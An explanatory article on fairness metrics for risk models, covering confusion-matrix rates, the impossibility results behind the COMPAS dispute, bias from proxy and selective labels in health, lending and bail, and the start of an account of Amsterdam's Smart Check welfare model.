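# Fairness metrics, and how bias in data, in model outputs and in deployment outcomes differ

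## What fairness metrics measure, and where they can be measured

A fairness metric is a number that compares how a model treats two or more groups of people, usually groups that discrimination law protects, such as those defined by race, sex or age. Courts, banks and employers use models to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, whether an applicant will repay a loan, or whether a candidate will do well in a job. Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness metrics, and a model can score well on one and badly on another on the same cases.

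Each metric describes one stage of a longer process. The process starts with what people do, such as whether a defendant commits another crime. Some of this is recorded, for example as an arrest or a missed payment. A developer trains a model on those records, and the model gives each new person a score. Someone, such as a judge setting bail, then sees the score and makes a decision. The decision affects the person, who may lose a job while in jail. Records of what happens afterwards become training data for the next model.

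Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, distinguish the attribute that matters, the recorded label that stands in for it, and the model's prediction. A sentencing court wants to know whether a defendant will reoffend, but the records show only rearrests, and Yeom and Tschantz cite evidence that police arrest Black Americans more often than white Americans for the same crime. A university wants students who will succeed, and trains its model on whether past students graduated within six years. In both examples, a person makes the final decision. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, likewise treat a score as an input to a larger procedure, such as a doctor's choice of treatment.

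Data bias is a systematic difference between a group's records and what is true of the group, or between the people in the records and the people missing from them. Output disparity is a difference between groups in a model's scores, recommendations or errors on a given set of cases. Outcome disparity is a difference between groups, after deployment, in the decisions people receive or in how those decisions affect them.

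Most fairness testing is done on model outputs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes standard practice as picking one metric, computing it as a single value on a test set (recorded cases held back from training) and comparing that value with a fixed threshold.

### The confusion matrix and its rates

Suppose a model either flags a person or does not, and records later show whether the predicted event happened. Each person then falls into one of the four cells of a table called the confusion matrix. To compare groups, an analyst makes a separate matrix for each group.

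| | Event did not happen | Event happened |
|---|---|---|
| Model did not flag | True negative | False negative |
| Model flagged | False positive | True positive |

The usual rates are all fractions of these counts, and much of the confusion about them comes from the denominators.

| Rate | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | People for whom the event happened | The whole group |
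| Selection rate | People the model flagged | The whole group |
| True positive rate (TPR) | True positives | People for whom the event happened |
| False positive rate (FPR) | False positives | People for whom the event did not happen |
| False discovery rate | False positives | People the model flagged |
| False positive share | False positives | The whole group |

The bottom three rows count the same wrongly flagged people but can give very different numbers. The false positive share is less common than the other two, though one city chose it to test its own model. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct, which equals one minus the false discovery rate. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. A US employment guideline treats a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign.

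Many models give a score instead of a yes or no. Calibration means that a given score corresponds to the same probability of the event in every group. If 70% of the men with a certain score repay their loans, then 70% of the women with that score should too. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that when a cutoff is applied to a calibrated score, the flags can still be right more often in one group than in another. With a cutoff of 4 on a ten-point scale, for example, the flagged people in one group may mostly have fives while those in another mostly have nines.

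Which error harms the person being judged also depends on whether a flag helps or hurts them. In lending, the predicted event is repayment and a flagged applicant gets a loan, so a false negative denies a loan to someone who would have repaid it. In bail decisions, the predicted event is a new crime and a flagged defendant may be jailed, so a false positive can jail someone who would not have committed one.

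### Who wants which criterion

A fairness criterion requires one or more of these rates to be equal across groups. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal selection rates. An auditor can check it without knowing how anyone's case turned out. According to Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, this is why many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. Demographic parity suits people who believe that the groups do not really differ and that any difference in the records comes from how the records were produced.

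Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to demographic parity. First, a bank could satisfy it by approving the same percentage of applicants in each group, even if it chose borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. This can happen without bad faith when the bank has little training data on one group. Second, where repayment rates differ between groups, demographic parity rules out even a model that predicts every repayment correctly.

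Hardt and colleagues instead propose equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates across groups. In lending, this means that people who would repay get loans at the same rate in every group. A qualified applicant would choose this criterion. The stricter version they propose, equalized odds, also requires equal false positive rates, so it covers people without the predicted outcome too, such as defendants who would not have reoffended. Both criteria depend on reliable records of outcomes. Yeom and Tschantz therefore match equalized odds with the belief that the records are accurate, and demographic parity with the belief that the groups are equal whatever the records show.

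Predictive parity requires positive predictive values to be equal across groups. A judge who acts on flags has good reason to want this, because a flag is then equally likely to be correct whichever group the defendant belongs to. Calibration has the same appeal for someone who works with scores. Without it, Kleinberg and colleagues observe, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. But predictive parity alone is a weak safeguard. A model can satisfy it while flagging 500 people in one group and only five in another of the same size, as long as 80% of the flags in each group are correct. Yeom and Tschantz show more generally that predictive parity does not limit how much a model can widen an existing gap.

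All of these tests are limited to the outcome, the prediction and the group, and don't take into account which facts about a person the model relied on. Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations can produce identical statistics of this kind even though most people would judge one fair and the other unfair, so collecting more data on these three variables would not tell them apart.

### Why the criteria conflict

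It would be convenient to demand everything at once. Simple counting rules this out. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The event happens for pN of them, and the model correctly flags TPR × pN. Since a share PPV of all flags is correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people for whom the event did not happen gives the identity that Chouldechova put at the centre of her paper:

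FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, only the base rate can vary on the right-hand side, so groups with different base rates must have different false positive rates.

For example, a model could have a true positive rate and a positive predictive value of 80% in two groups of 1,000 people each, with base rates of 50% and 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
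|---|---|---|
| Event happened | 500 | 200 |
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| People flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Event did not happen | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

This model satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity. It fails equalized odds because a person in group A for whom the event does not occur has four times the risk of being wrongly flagged. Its impact ratio is 0.4, half the four-fifths guideline's minimum of 0.8.

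Any fix involves a trade-off. If a developer lowers the false positive rate in group A to 5% and keeps the PPV at 80%, the TPR there has to fall from 80% to 20%, so the model finds 100 of the 500 people it should find. If the developer keeps the TPR at 80% instead, the PPV in group A has to rise to 94%, which requires a better model for that group and breaks predictive parity. Equalizing selection rates by flagging 500 people in group B, where the event happens to only 200, makes at least 300 of the flags wrong.

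Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict for a similar reason. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate. When both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). That product is zero only if the base rates are equal or the TPR equals the FPR. Bargh and colleagues reach this result graphically and give a made-up mortgage example in which a model meets both criteria. Of 6,000 experienced workers, 2,000 repay, and of 2,000 young workers, 200 do. The model selects 30% of the repayers and 30% of the defaulters in each group, and so 30% of each group overall, but it does no better than choosing applicants at random.

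### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became widely known through an argument about COMPAS, a set of risk scores for criminal defendants sold by a company then called Northpointe. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of its use in Broward County, Florida, where judges saw the scores when deciding whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Reporters obtained the scores through a public records request, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism. They counted defendants as flagged if they scored medium or high (5 or more out of 10).

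| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| True positive rate | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Northpointe answered that it had used unbiased scoring rules and that the groups had different distributions of scores. As evidence, Northpointe cited the bottom row, which shows that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups, and slightly more reliable for Black defendants.

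In its reply, ProPublica quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and biased from the defendant's. ProPublica also pointed out that among Black defendants, COMPAS had flagged 59% and 51% were rearrested, while among white defendants, it had flagged 35% and 39% were rearrested. In the same reply, ProPublica mixed up two denominators, which is easy to do. It wrote that the score misclassified 45% of Black "higher risk defendants", but 45% is the share of Black defendants with no new arrest who were flagged. Of the Black defendants who were flagged, 37% had no new arrest.

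The counts fit the identity exactly. The odds of rearrest were 1,901 to 1,795 for Black defendants and 966 to 1,488 for white defendants. Combining these odds with each group's PPV and TPR in the formula gives false positive rates of 44.9% and 23.5%, respectively. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that both sides were right by their own measures, which is hard to dispute on the arithmetic.

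The base rates may deserve less weight because they measure rearrest rather than reoffending. Chouldechova notes that US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the national figures she used, so many people counted as non-recidivists may have reoffended. If the police catch one group more often than another, comparing the groups' rates is misleading. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) also disputes that there is any evidence of a significantly higher rate of offending among Black people. The identity holds for rearrests either way, but if the true rates of offending are equal, the conflict in Broward County came from the records rather than the defendants' behavior.

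### What the theorems prove

Chouldechova's result follows directly from the identity. When base rates differ, a model that satisfies predictive parity cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, except in the degenerate cases where its flags are always right or always wrong. She calculates that lowering COMPAS's false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate, with the same PPV for both groups, would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested. For at least some uses, she leans towards letting the PPVs differ, and she finds that even a small difference allows a wide range of error rates.

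Kleinberg and colleagues prove a companion theorem for scores, which shows that three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The conditions are calibration within each group, an equal average score across groups among people for whom the event occurs, and an equal average score across groups among people for whom it does not. Their calibration condition is slightly stricter than the one above, since a score of 0.7 must correspond to an actual frequency of 70%.

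The proof is short. Let y be the average score of people for whom the event is true and x the average for everyone else. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of people for whom the event is true, so that per head

(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y).

The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the groups have different base rates (p), the equation can hold for both only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, giving everyone the same score can satisfy all three conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that nearly satisfying all three requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. These results hold however the scores are produced, so a panel of human experts would face the same constraint.

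These theorems establish that some gap must exist, but not that the gap in any particular model is as small as it could be. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) reports a search among models that scored within 1% of the best one on the training objective. The search reduced the largest difference in error rates between any two subgroups to 5% on the test set. A vendor who cites base rates has therefore explained why a disparity exists, but still needs to explain its size.

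The theorems also don't cover how a disparity affects people. Chouldechova links a disparity to its effect with a deliberately crude sentencing rule, under which flagged defendants get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the gap in average penalty between groups is then the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If Broward County had jailed every flagged defendant for 100 days and released the rest, then among defendants with no later arrest, Black defendants would have spent an average of 45 days in jail and white defendants 23. Judges do not follow scores so mechanically, and some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets extra help. In those agencies, the same output disparity would send more of the help to Black defendants.

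In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) doubts that a model's statistics are more than vaguely related to what happens to people. He argues that even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, jailing people for crimes they have not yet committed would be just as objectionable. He still regards unequal error rates as a meaningful diagnostic that might point to discrimination in the wider system, but he rejects equalizing them as a constraint for developers to satisfy.

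### The cases behind the number

The COMPAS figures depend on which defendants ProPublica counted and which scores it treated as flags. ProPublica received scores for 18,610 people and dropped those scored at parole, probation or another stage, which left 11,757 pretrial defendants. The contingency tables cover 7,214 of them. When the reporters counted only high scores as flags, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged, compared with twice as likely under the original cutoff.

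ProPublica meant to keep only people with at least two years of follow-up. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had mistakenly applied this rule only to defendants who were not rearrested. Of the people screened after 1 April 2014, too late for a full two years, ProPublica removed those with no new arrest and kept those with one. This left 998 extra recidivists in the data. Before the paper appeared, many researchers had used the dataset to test their own methods, and Northpointe had used it in its defence, apparently without noticing the error.

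Removing the 998 leaves COMPAS itself unchanged but lowers the rearrest rate from 51% to 43% for Black defendants and from 39% to 30% for white defendants. The PPV falls from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants. The false positive rates stay the same because they depend only on people with no new arrest, whom the mistake did not affect. The correction therefore leaves ProPublica's main finding unchanged and somewhat weakens Northpointe's, since flags are less reliable for both groups and the difference between the groups grows from four points to six.

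Splitting the data by race, sex and age together soon produces groups with very few people, and Ferrara shows that standard metrics then often show violations that are essentially noise. In a group with 20 people for whom the event did not happen, one more wrong flag raises the false positive rate by five percentage points, which is as large as group B's entire false positive rate in the example above.

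The false positive rate of 44.9% describes how COMPAS classified 1,795 people whom one Florida county screened in 2013 and 2014 and whom the police did not arrest again within two years. Every metric in this section also describes a specific set of cases, and its value depends on which cases are included.

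## How flawed records make a biased model look fair

Developers usually test a model by splitting one set of records at random, training the model on one part and measuring its errors on the other. This can reveal that a model has only memorised its training cases, but not that the records are wrong, because both parts contain those errors in about the same proportions.

Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 300 need extra medical care. The records list all 300 in group A but only 200 in group B, because the other 100 never saw a doctor. A model that reproduces these records perfectly has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity. But it misses a third of the people in group B who need care. A better model that found all 300 in each group would do worse on both metrics, because the extra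 100 people in group B would count as false positives, giving that group a false positive rate of 12.5%. This model would score higher on demographic parity, but only because that metric ignores the recorded outcomes.

Records can mislead in this way if they contain proxy labels, which stand in for the quantity that matters, or selective labels, which exist only for people who received a particular earlier decision.

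### Health cost in place of health need

Many US hospitals and insurers run care management programs, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the organisations use software to pick patients. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used of them at a large academic hospital. Outside researchers rarely see more than a commercial model's outputs, but this team also had the model's inputs, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later medical records.

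The sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

At the same score, Black patients were sicker than white patients. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at any given score.

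The model did not use race as an input. Its developer trained it to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year, reasonably assuming that sicker people cost more. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including lower trust in the health system, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and poverty, which makes it harder to get to appointments even with insurance. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

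A fairness test against cost would have passed this model.

| At the same score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Next year's cost, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Next year's cost, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The costs in each row differ by less than 5%, so the scores were well calibrated for what they predicted. Comparing selection rates would not have revealed the bias either. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so they were about 1.6 times as likely as white patients to score that high. An auditor applying the four-fifths guideline would have flagged possible bias against white patients.

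To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of those selected for extra care rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps relied on how many conditions each patient actually had, which would not be available to any model in advance, so 46.5% is more a measure of the gap than a forecast of a better model's results.

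The team also trained three new models on the same inputs, changing only the label. The results below are for patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

| Training label | Black patients' share of the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
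| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models predict who needs care reasonably well by the usual standards of accuracy, but the choice of label nearly doubled Black patients' share. Doctors, who had the final say on enrolment, corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the program, compared with the 18.3% expected from a random draw of patients with the same scores.

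The data on chronic conditions also come from records, and a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. If this is more common among Black patients, the true gap is larger than the reported one. The laboratory results partly protect against this error, but only for patients who were tested.

When Obermeyer and colleagues took their findings to the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. Training the model to predict an index that combined cost and health, instead of cost alone, cut that excess by 84% to 7,758 without a fairness constraint.

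Proxy labels are common elsewhere. Hiring models often predict supervisors' ratings, crime models predict recorded crime, which depends on where police commanders send officers, and a welfare model in Amsterdam learned from labels that rested on caseworkers' subjective judgments. In cases like these there may be no better column to switch to. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, therefore treat a recorded decision, such as whether an employer called an applicant back, as a faulty measurement of the decision the applicant deserved. Nobody observes the deserved decision, so they need assumptions to recover it:

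- The deserved decision does not depend on group membership once the relevant qualifications are known.
- Bias runs in one direction, so the disadvantaged group never gets undeserved favours and the advantaged group never suffers undeserved refusals.
- Some variable helps to predict the deserved decision but has no effect on how bias distorts it.

Under these conditions, they can estimate how often recorded and deserved decisions differ, and they offer ways to check how much the estimate changes if an assumption fails. The results depend heavily on the one-directional assumption, because it determines in advance which group the errors hurt. The method also accepts qualifications as they stand, even if earlier discrimination affected who could get them.

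### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Even when the recorded labels are accurate, some people have no label. A bank finds out whether someone repays only if it makes the loan, and a court finds out whether a defendant would skip trial only if a judge releases them. But the model has to assess all applicants or defendants, including the kinds of people who were previously denied loans or release.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 loan applicants, 600 of whom would repay. Past lenders approved 480 of these repayers in group A but only 270 in group B, and the records include no other repayers. A new model approves 90% of the recorded repayers in each group but only 30% of the unrecorded ones. We would expect a gap between recorded and unrecorded repayers because past lenders chose people with long credit histories and steady incomes, and a model trained on their choices favors the same traits.

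| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 600 | 600 |
| Repayers on record | 480 | 270 |
| Recorded repayers the model approves (90%) | 432 | 243 |
| Repayers not on record | 120 | 330 |
| Unrecorded repayers the model approves (30%) | 36 | 99 |
| True positive rate on the record | 90% | 90% |
| True positive rate among all repayers | 78% | 57% |

The model satisfies equal opportunity exactly in the recorded data but fails it by 21 percentage points among all applicants. This gap is the product of two differences. Past lenders approved 80% of the repayers in group A and 45% in group B, a difference of 35 points, and the model's approval rate is 60 points higher for recorded repayers than for unrecorded ones (0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21). If past lenders had approved the same share of repayers in both groups, the model's error rates in the recorded data would have been too low by the same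 amount for each group, and the comparison between groups would have been sound.

Kallus and Zhou (2018) give the general theory in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*. They consider a developer who uses the adjustment Hardt and colleagues proposed, setting a separate cutoff for each group so that the true positive rates match on the record. The gap that remains in the full population is the difference between the two groups' changes in true positive rate from the record to the population. In the loan example, the rate falls by 12 points in group A and by 33 in group B, so the gap is again 21 points.

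Kallus and Zhou trace the unequal changes to what they call disparate benefit of the doubt. If past lenders gave group A the benefit of the doubt but demanded more of group B, the recorded repayers in group A include people with mediocre scores, while those in group B mostly have high scores. A developer who wants to approve 90% of recorded repayers in each group can then set a higher cutoff for group B, which shuts out the same people earlier lenders refused. Kallus and Zhou prove that the adjusted model never favours group B, and in some cases harms it, whenever recorded repayers score lower than repayers in general in group A and higher in group B. That condition is demanding, because a lender who cares about profit will pick high scorers from every group. They therefore prove a weaker version, in which selection raises scores in both groups but raises them more in group B over the relevant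 range of cutoffs.

In a simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, the scores were correct for everyone, and only the fairness adjustment used the incomplete records. The adjusted cutoff for the disadvantaged group was still always higher than it would have been with complete data. Equalizing true positive rates at any level between 58% and 95% in those records would have left that group worse off in the population.

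Kallus and Zhou also tried this on New York City's records of police stops. They trained a model to predict whether searching a person suspected of carrying a weapon would find one, and adjusted it so that it wrongly targeted 11% of the innocent people in the records from every racial group. They then estimated that, across the city's whole population, the rate would still be 11% for non-Hispanic white people, but 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people, 16% for a mixed "other" category and 20% for white Hispanic people. These estimates assume that, within each police precinct and racial group, the people officers stopped resembled everyone else in all the other data the model used, including the reasons for suspicion. Officers supposedly stopped people because they looked suspicious, so this assumption is hard to believe, and the direction of the result is more convincing than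 the exact percentages.

The problem gets worse when the model itself makes the decisions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that zero disparity among the people a policy accepted does not imply zero disparity overall. Testing equal opportunity only on accepted people cannot detect unfairness, because the policy approved every repayer among them, making the true positive rate 100% in every group.

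They simulated lenders to see what this does in practice. Three existing methods for enforcing fairness, which could use only the outcomes of approved applicants, left gaps of 30 to 41 points between groups' true positive rates. A method with no fairness goal left a gap of 38 points. When one of the three had access to every applicant's outcome, its gap fell to 5 points. So the methods failed mainly for lack of data, though the simulation used a very simple model of credit, with scores from one to ten.

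### Recovering the missing outcomes

When a lender keeps the applications it rejected, an analyst can try reweighting. If the lender approved only one in five applicants with short credit histories, each such approved applicant counts as five when the analyst computes the true positive rate. Kallus and Zhou show that this gives the correct rate for the population as long as, among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, the past decision was unrelated to the outcome. The assumption fails if a loan officer noticed something in an interview and didn't record it, or if creditworthy applicants took better offers elsewhere.

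Researchers can avoid that assumption when studying courts, because courts often assign judges to cases more or less at random. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) first imagine a judge who releases almost everyone. Her defendants are typical of all defendants, so their rate of misconduct (missing court or being rearrested) is close to what it would be if every judge released everyone. No real judge in New York City is that lenient, but some release 85% or more. For each race, the economists plot judges' release rates against the misconduct rates of the people they released, then extend the trend to a release rate of 100%.

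An estimated 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would engage in misconduct if released. Among defendants whom judges released, the rates were only 27% and 34%. Estimates that cover all defendants make it possible to compare white and Black defendants who have the same potential for misconduct. Judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants, and 4.2 points of that gap remained between defendants with the same potential.

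In a companion paper, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) applied the method to an algorithm that made recommendations for 595,186 New York cases. They had trained it without using race, and only on defendants whom judges released. When they set it to recommend release as often as the judges did, about 73% of the time, it recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with equal misconduct potential. Most of the gap came from defendants who would have engaged in misconduct. The estimates imply that the algorithm would have released about 65% of the white defendants in this group and 49% of the Black defendants. An equal opportunity test limited to defendants who would not have engaged in misconduct could have missed this gap.

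The same study shows that selective labels do not always hide much. When the economists used only released defendants, as an ordinary audit would, their estimate was just 1.2 points lower. A likely reason is that New York judges released most defendants in both groups, 76% of white and 69% of Black defendants, so the records were similarly incomplete. In the loan example, by contrast, the shares on record were 80% and 45%.

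Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, found much the same when they corrected a risk model for the missing outcomes. The correction reduced its mean squared error by about 12.5% but barely changed the racial gap, which came from the inputs. For example, Black defendants were more likely to have a past felony conviction than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, and the model counted convictions as a sign of risk. Removing the part of each input that differed by race between defendants with the same potential eliminated the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. This adjustment requires using race explicitly, which could expose a court to a different kind of discrimination claim.

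The judge method works only if cases are assigned to judges almost at random, judges affect misconduct only through the decision to release, and the trend among lenient judges extends to the people whom even they would detain. It also doesn't solve the proxy problem, because misconduct includes rearrest, which partly reflects police decisions.

Where chance assignment is unavailable, an analyst can report bounds on the gap in true positive rates. Suppose an auditor of the loan model has only the records of past loans, but knows that 600 people in each group would repay. If the model approves none of the unrecorded repayers, the true positive rates are 72% in group A and 40.5% in group B. If it approves all of them, the rates are 92% and 95.5%. The gap could be anything from 51.5 points in favour of group A to 23.5 points in favour of group B, so the auditor cannot tell from the records which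 group the model favours. If the auditor assumes that the model approves unrecorded repayers at the same rate in both groups, and at no higher rate than recorded ones, the range shrinks to between zero and 31.5 points in favour of group A. This narrower range depends on that assumption, which is at least visible to the reader.

Another option is to fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, but prediction errors can distort a comparison of the share of each group that would repay. Valdrighi and colleagues show that each group's estimate is off by its rejection rate multiplied by the average prediction error among its rejected applicants. If a lender rejects 40% of group A and 70% of group B, and the predictions overstate the repayment rate of rejected applicants by 10 percentage points in both groups, the estimates are 4 points too high for group A and 7 for group B. The estimated difference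 between the groups is therefore off by 3 points, even though the predictions are equally wrong for both.

Checking those predictions requires some outcomes for people like the ones the lender rejects. The most direct way to get them is exploration, which means approving some applicants the model would normally reject. Approving a random sample of these applicants would give an unbiased picture of the rest. Valdrighi and colleagues use a milder form, in which the policy gives applicants whose repayment is uncertain some chance of approval and avoids too sharp a cutoff between approval and rejection. In their simulated lending market, this reduced the gap in true positive rates to 3 points. Starting from 1,000 units of money, the lender's balance averaged 1,246, compared with 1,625 for the method with no fairness goal. The version with access to every outcome averaged 1,157, which suggests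 that fairness, rather than exploration, accounted for most of the difference.

Real exploration also causes harm that such a balance leaves out. A borrower who defaults on an experimental loan damages their credit record, and a court can hardly release defendants it believes are dangerous to improve its statistics.

### When an accurate model has unequal metrics

The metrics can be hard to interpret even when the records are good. Suppose every applicant's outcome is known, and in every group 90% of people with strong credit files repay and 30% of people with weak files do. A model gives each person the correct probability of repaying, and the bank approves anyone above 50%.

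| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong files (all approved) | 800 | 400 |
| Weak files (all rejected) | 200 | 600 |
| Would repay | 780 | 540 |
| True positive rate | 92% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 36% | 9% |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 90% |

The true positive rates are about 26 points apart. This gap is larger than in the earlier example, where the model did treat unrecorded repayers badly, but here it exists only because the groups have different mixes of files. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that such gaps are normal in disaggregated evaluations, which report a model's performance separately for each group. They examined several ways in which groups can differ, such as in their characteristics, in how common the outcome is, or in how characteristics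 relate to the outcome. The best possible model did not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of these cases.

Pfohl and colleagues suggest adding a controlled evaluation, which reweights the cases so that the groups have the same mix of a chosen characteristic. If group A's applicants are reweighted to include 40% strong files and 60% weak ones, its true positive rate falls to 67%, the same as group B's. The difference in files therefore explains the whole gap. On US census data, they found that people's characteristics explained more of the racial differences in performance for predictions of income than for predictions of enrolment in public health insurance. In the insurance task, adding race as an input improved the model's predictions for nearly every group.

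A gap between the groups may still be bad even if it can be explained. The bank turns away a third of the people in group B who would repay, and they may have weak files because earlier lenders refused them credit. Pfohl and colleagues assume that predicting accurately for every group serves the fairness goal, and they warn that this assumption needs its own justification. A poor model can also pass a controlled evaluation. For example, a model that ignored credit files and scored everyone at random would perform equally for both groups after the reweighting.

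Selective records undermine this approach as well. If past decisions depended only on characteristics that the model uses, a model that is optimal on the records is also optimal for the population. But if the decisions also depended on the outcome itself, for instance because loan officers had private information about who would repay, a model can be calibrated for every group in the records and still be miscalibrated for the people it is later applied to. A controlled evaluation on the same records would not detect this miscalibration.

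## Why a result on test data may not hold in live use

Even accurate and complete records describe only the people in them. In live use, a model is applied to other people, usually from a later year and sometimes from another place, and the event it predicts may be more or less common among them. A difference between the cases a model is tested on and the cases it is used on is called distribution shift. It can lower the model's accuracy for everyone, and it can open, close or reverse a gap between groups even though the model hasn't changed.

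Researchers need results from before and after deployment to check whether a test result holds in live use, and public bodies seldom release both. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of decisions in a public employment system, describes the evidence on deployed public-sector AI as limited. Research on Germany's employment service, for instance, evaluated models that the service never deployed. Amsterdam's welfare department, an exception, tested a model for bias, corrected it, tried it on live applications, and gave reporters the counts from each stage.

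### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city policy adviser cited in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted the model to be less biased than its staff and to lead to fewer investigations, with a higher share finding real problems.

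The fullest technical account of Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The model used 15 features of an application, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided obvious stand-ins for them, such as postal codes. They chose a type of model that lets staff see how each feature affected a score. Any application scoring above 0.56 was sent for further investigation.

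The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while the old process flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. The training data therefore came from people whom caseworkers had already found suspicious, but the model then had to score every applicant.

The city defined a fair model as one with equal false positive shares, meaning that wrongly flagged people make up the same percentage of every group. It reasoned that a needless investigation is a burden that groups should bear equally. It rejected the false discovery rate because it saw that metric as measuring the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable people. The false positive share is also easier to compute in live use, because an auditor has to check only the flagged applications, whereas the false positive rate also requires knowing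 how many of the unflagged ones were in order.

Lighthouse Reports gives four metrics for the city's first model.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |

Three of the four metrics are worse for non-Dutch applicants, while the false discovery rate is worse for Dutch applicants. The false positive share equals the selection rate multiplied by the false discovery rate, so a group whose flags are more accurate can still have a larger share of its members wrongly flagged, because the model flags so many of them.

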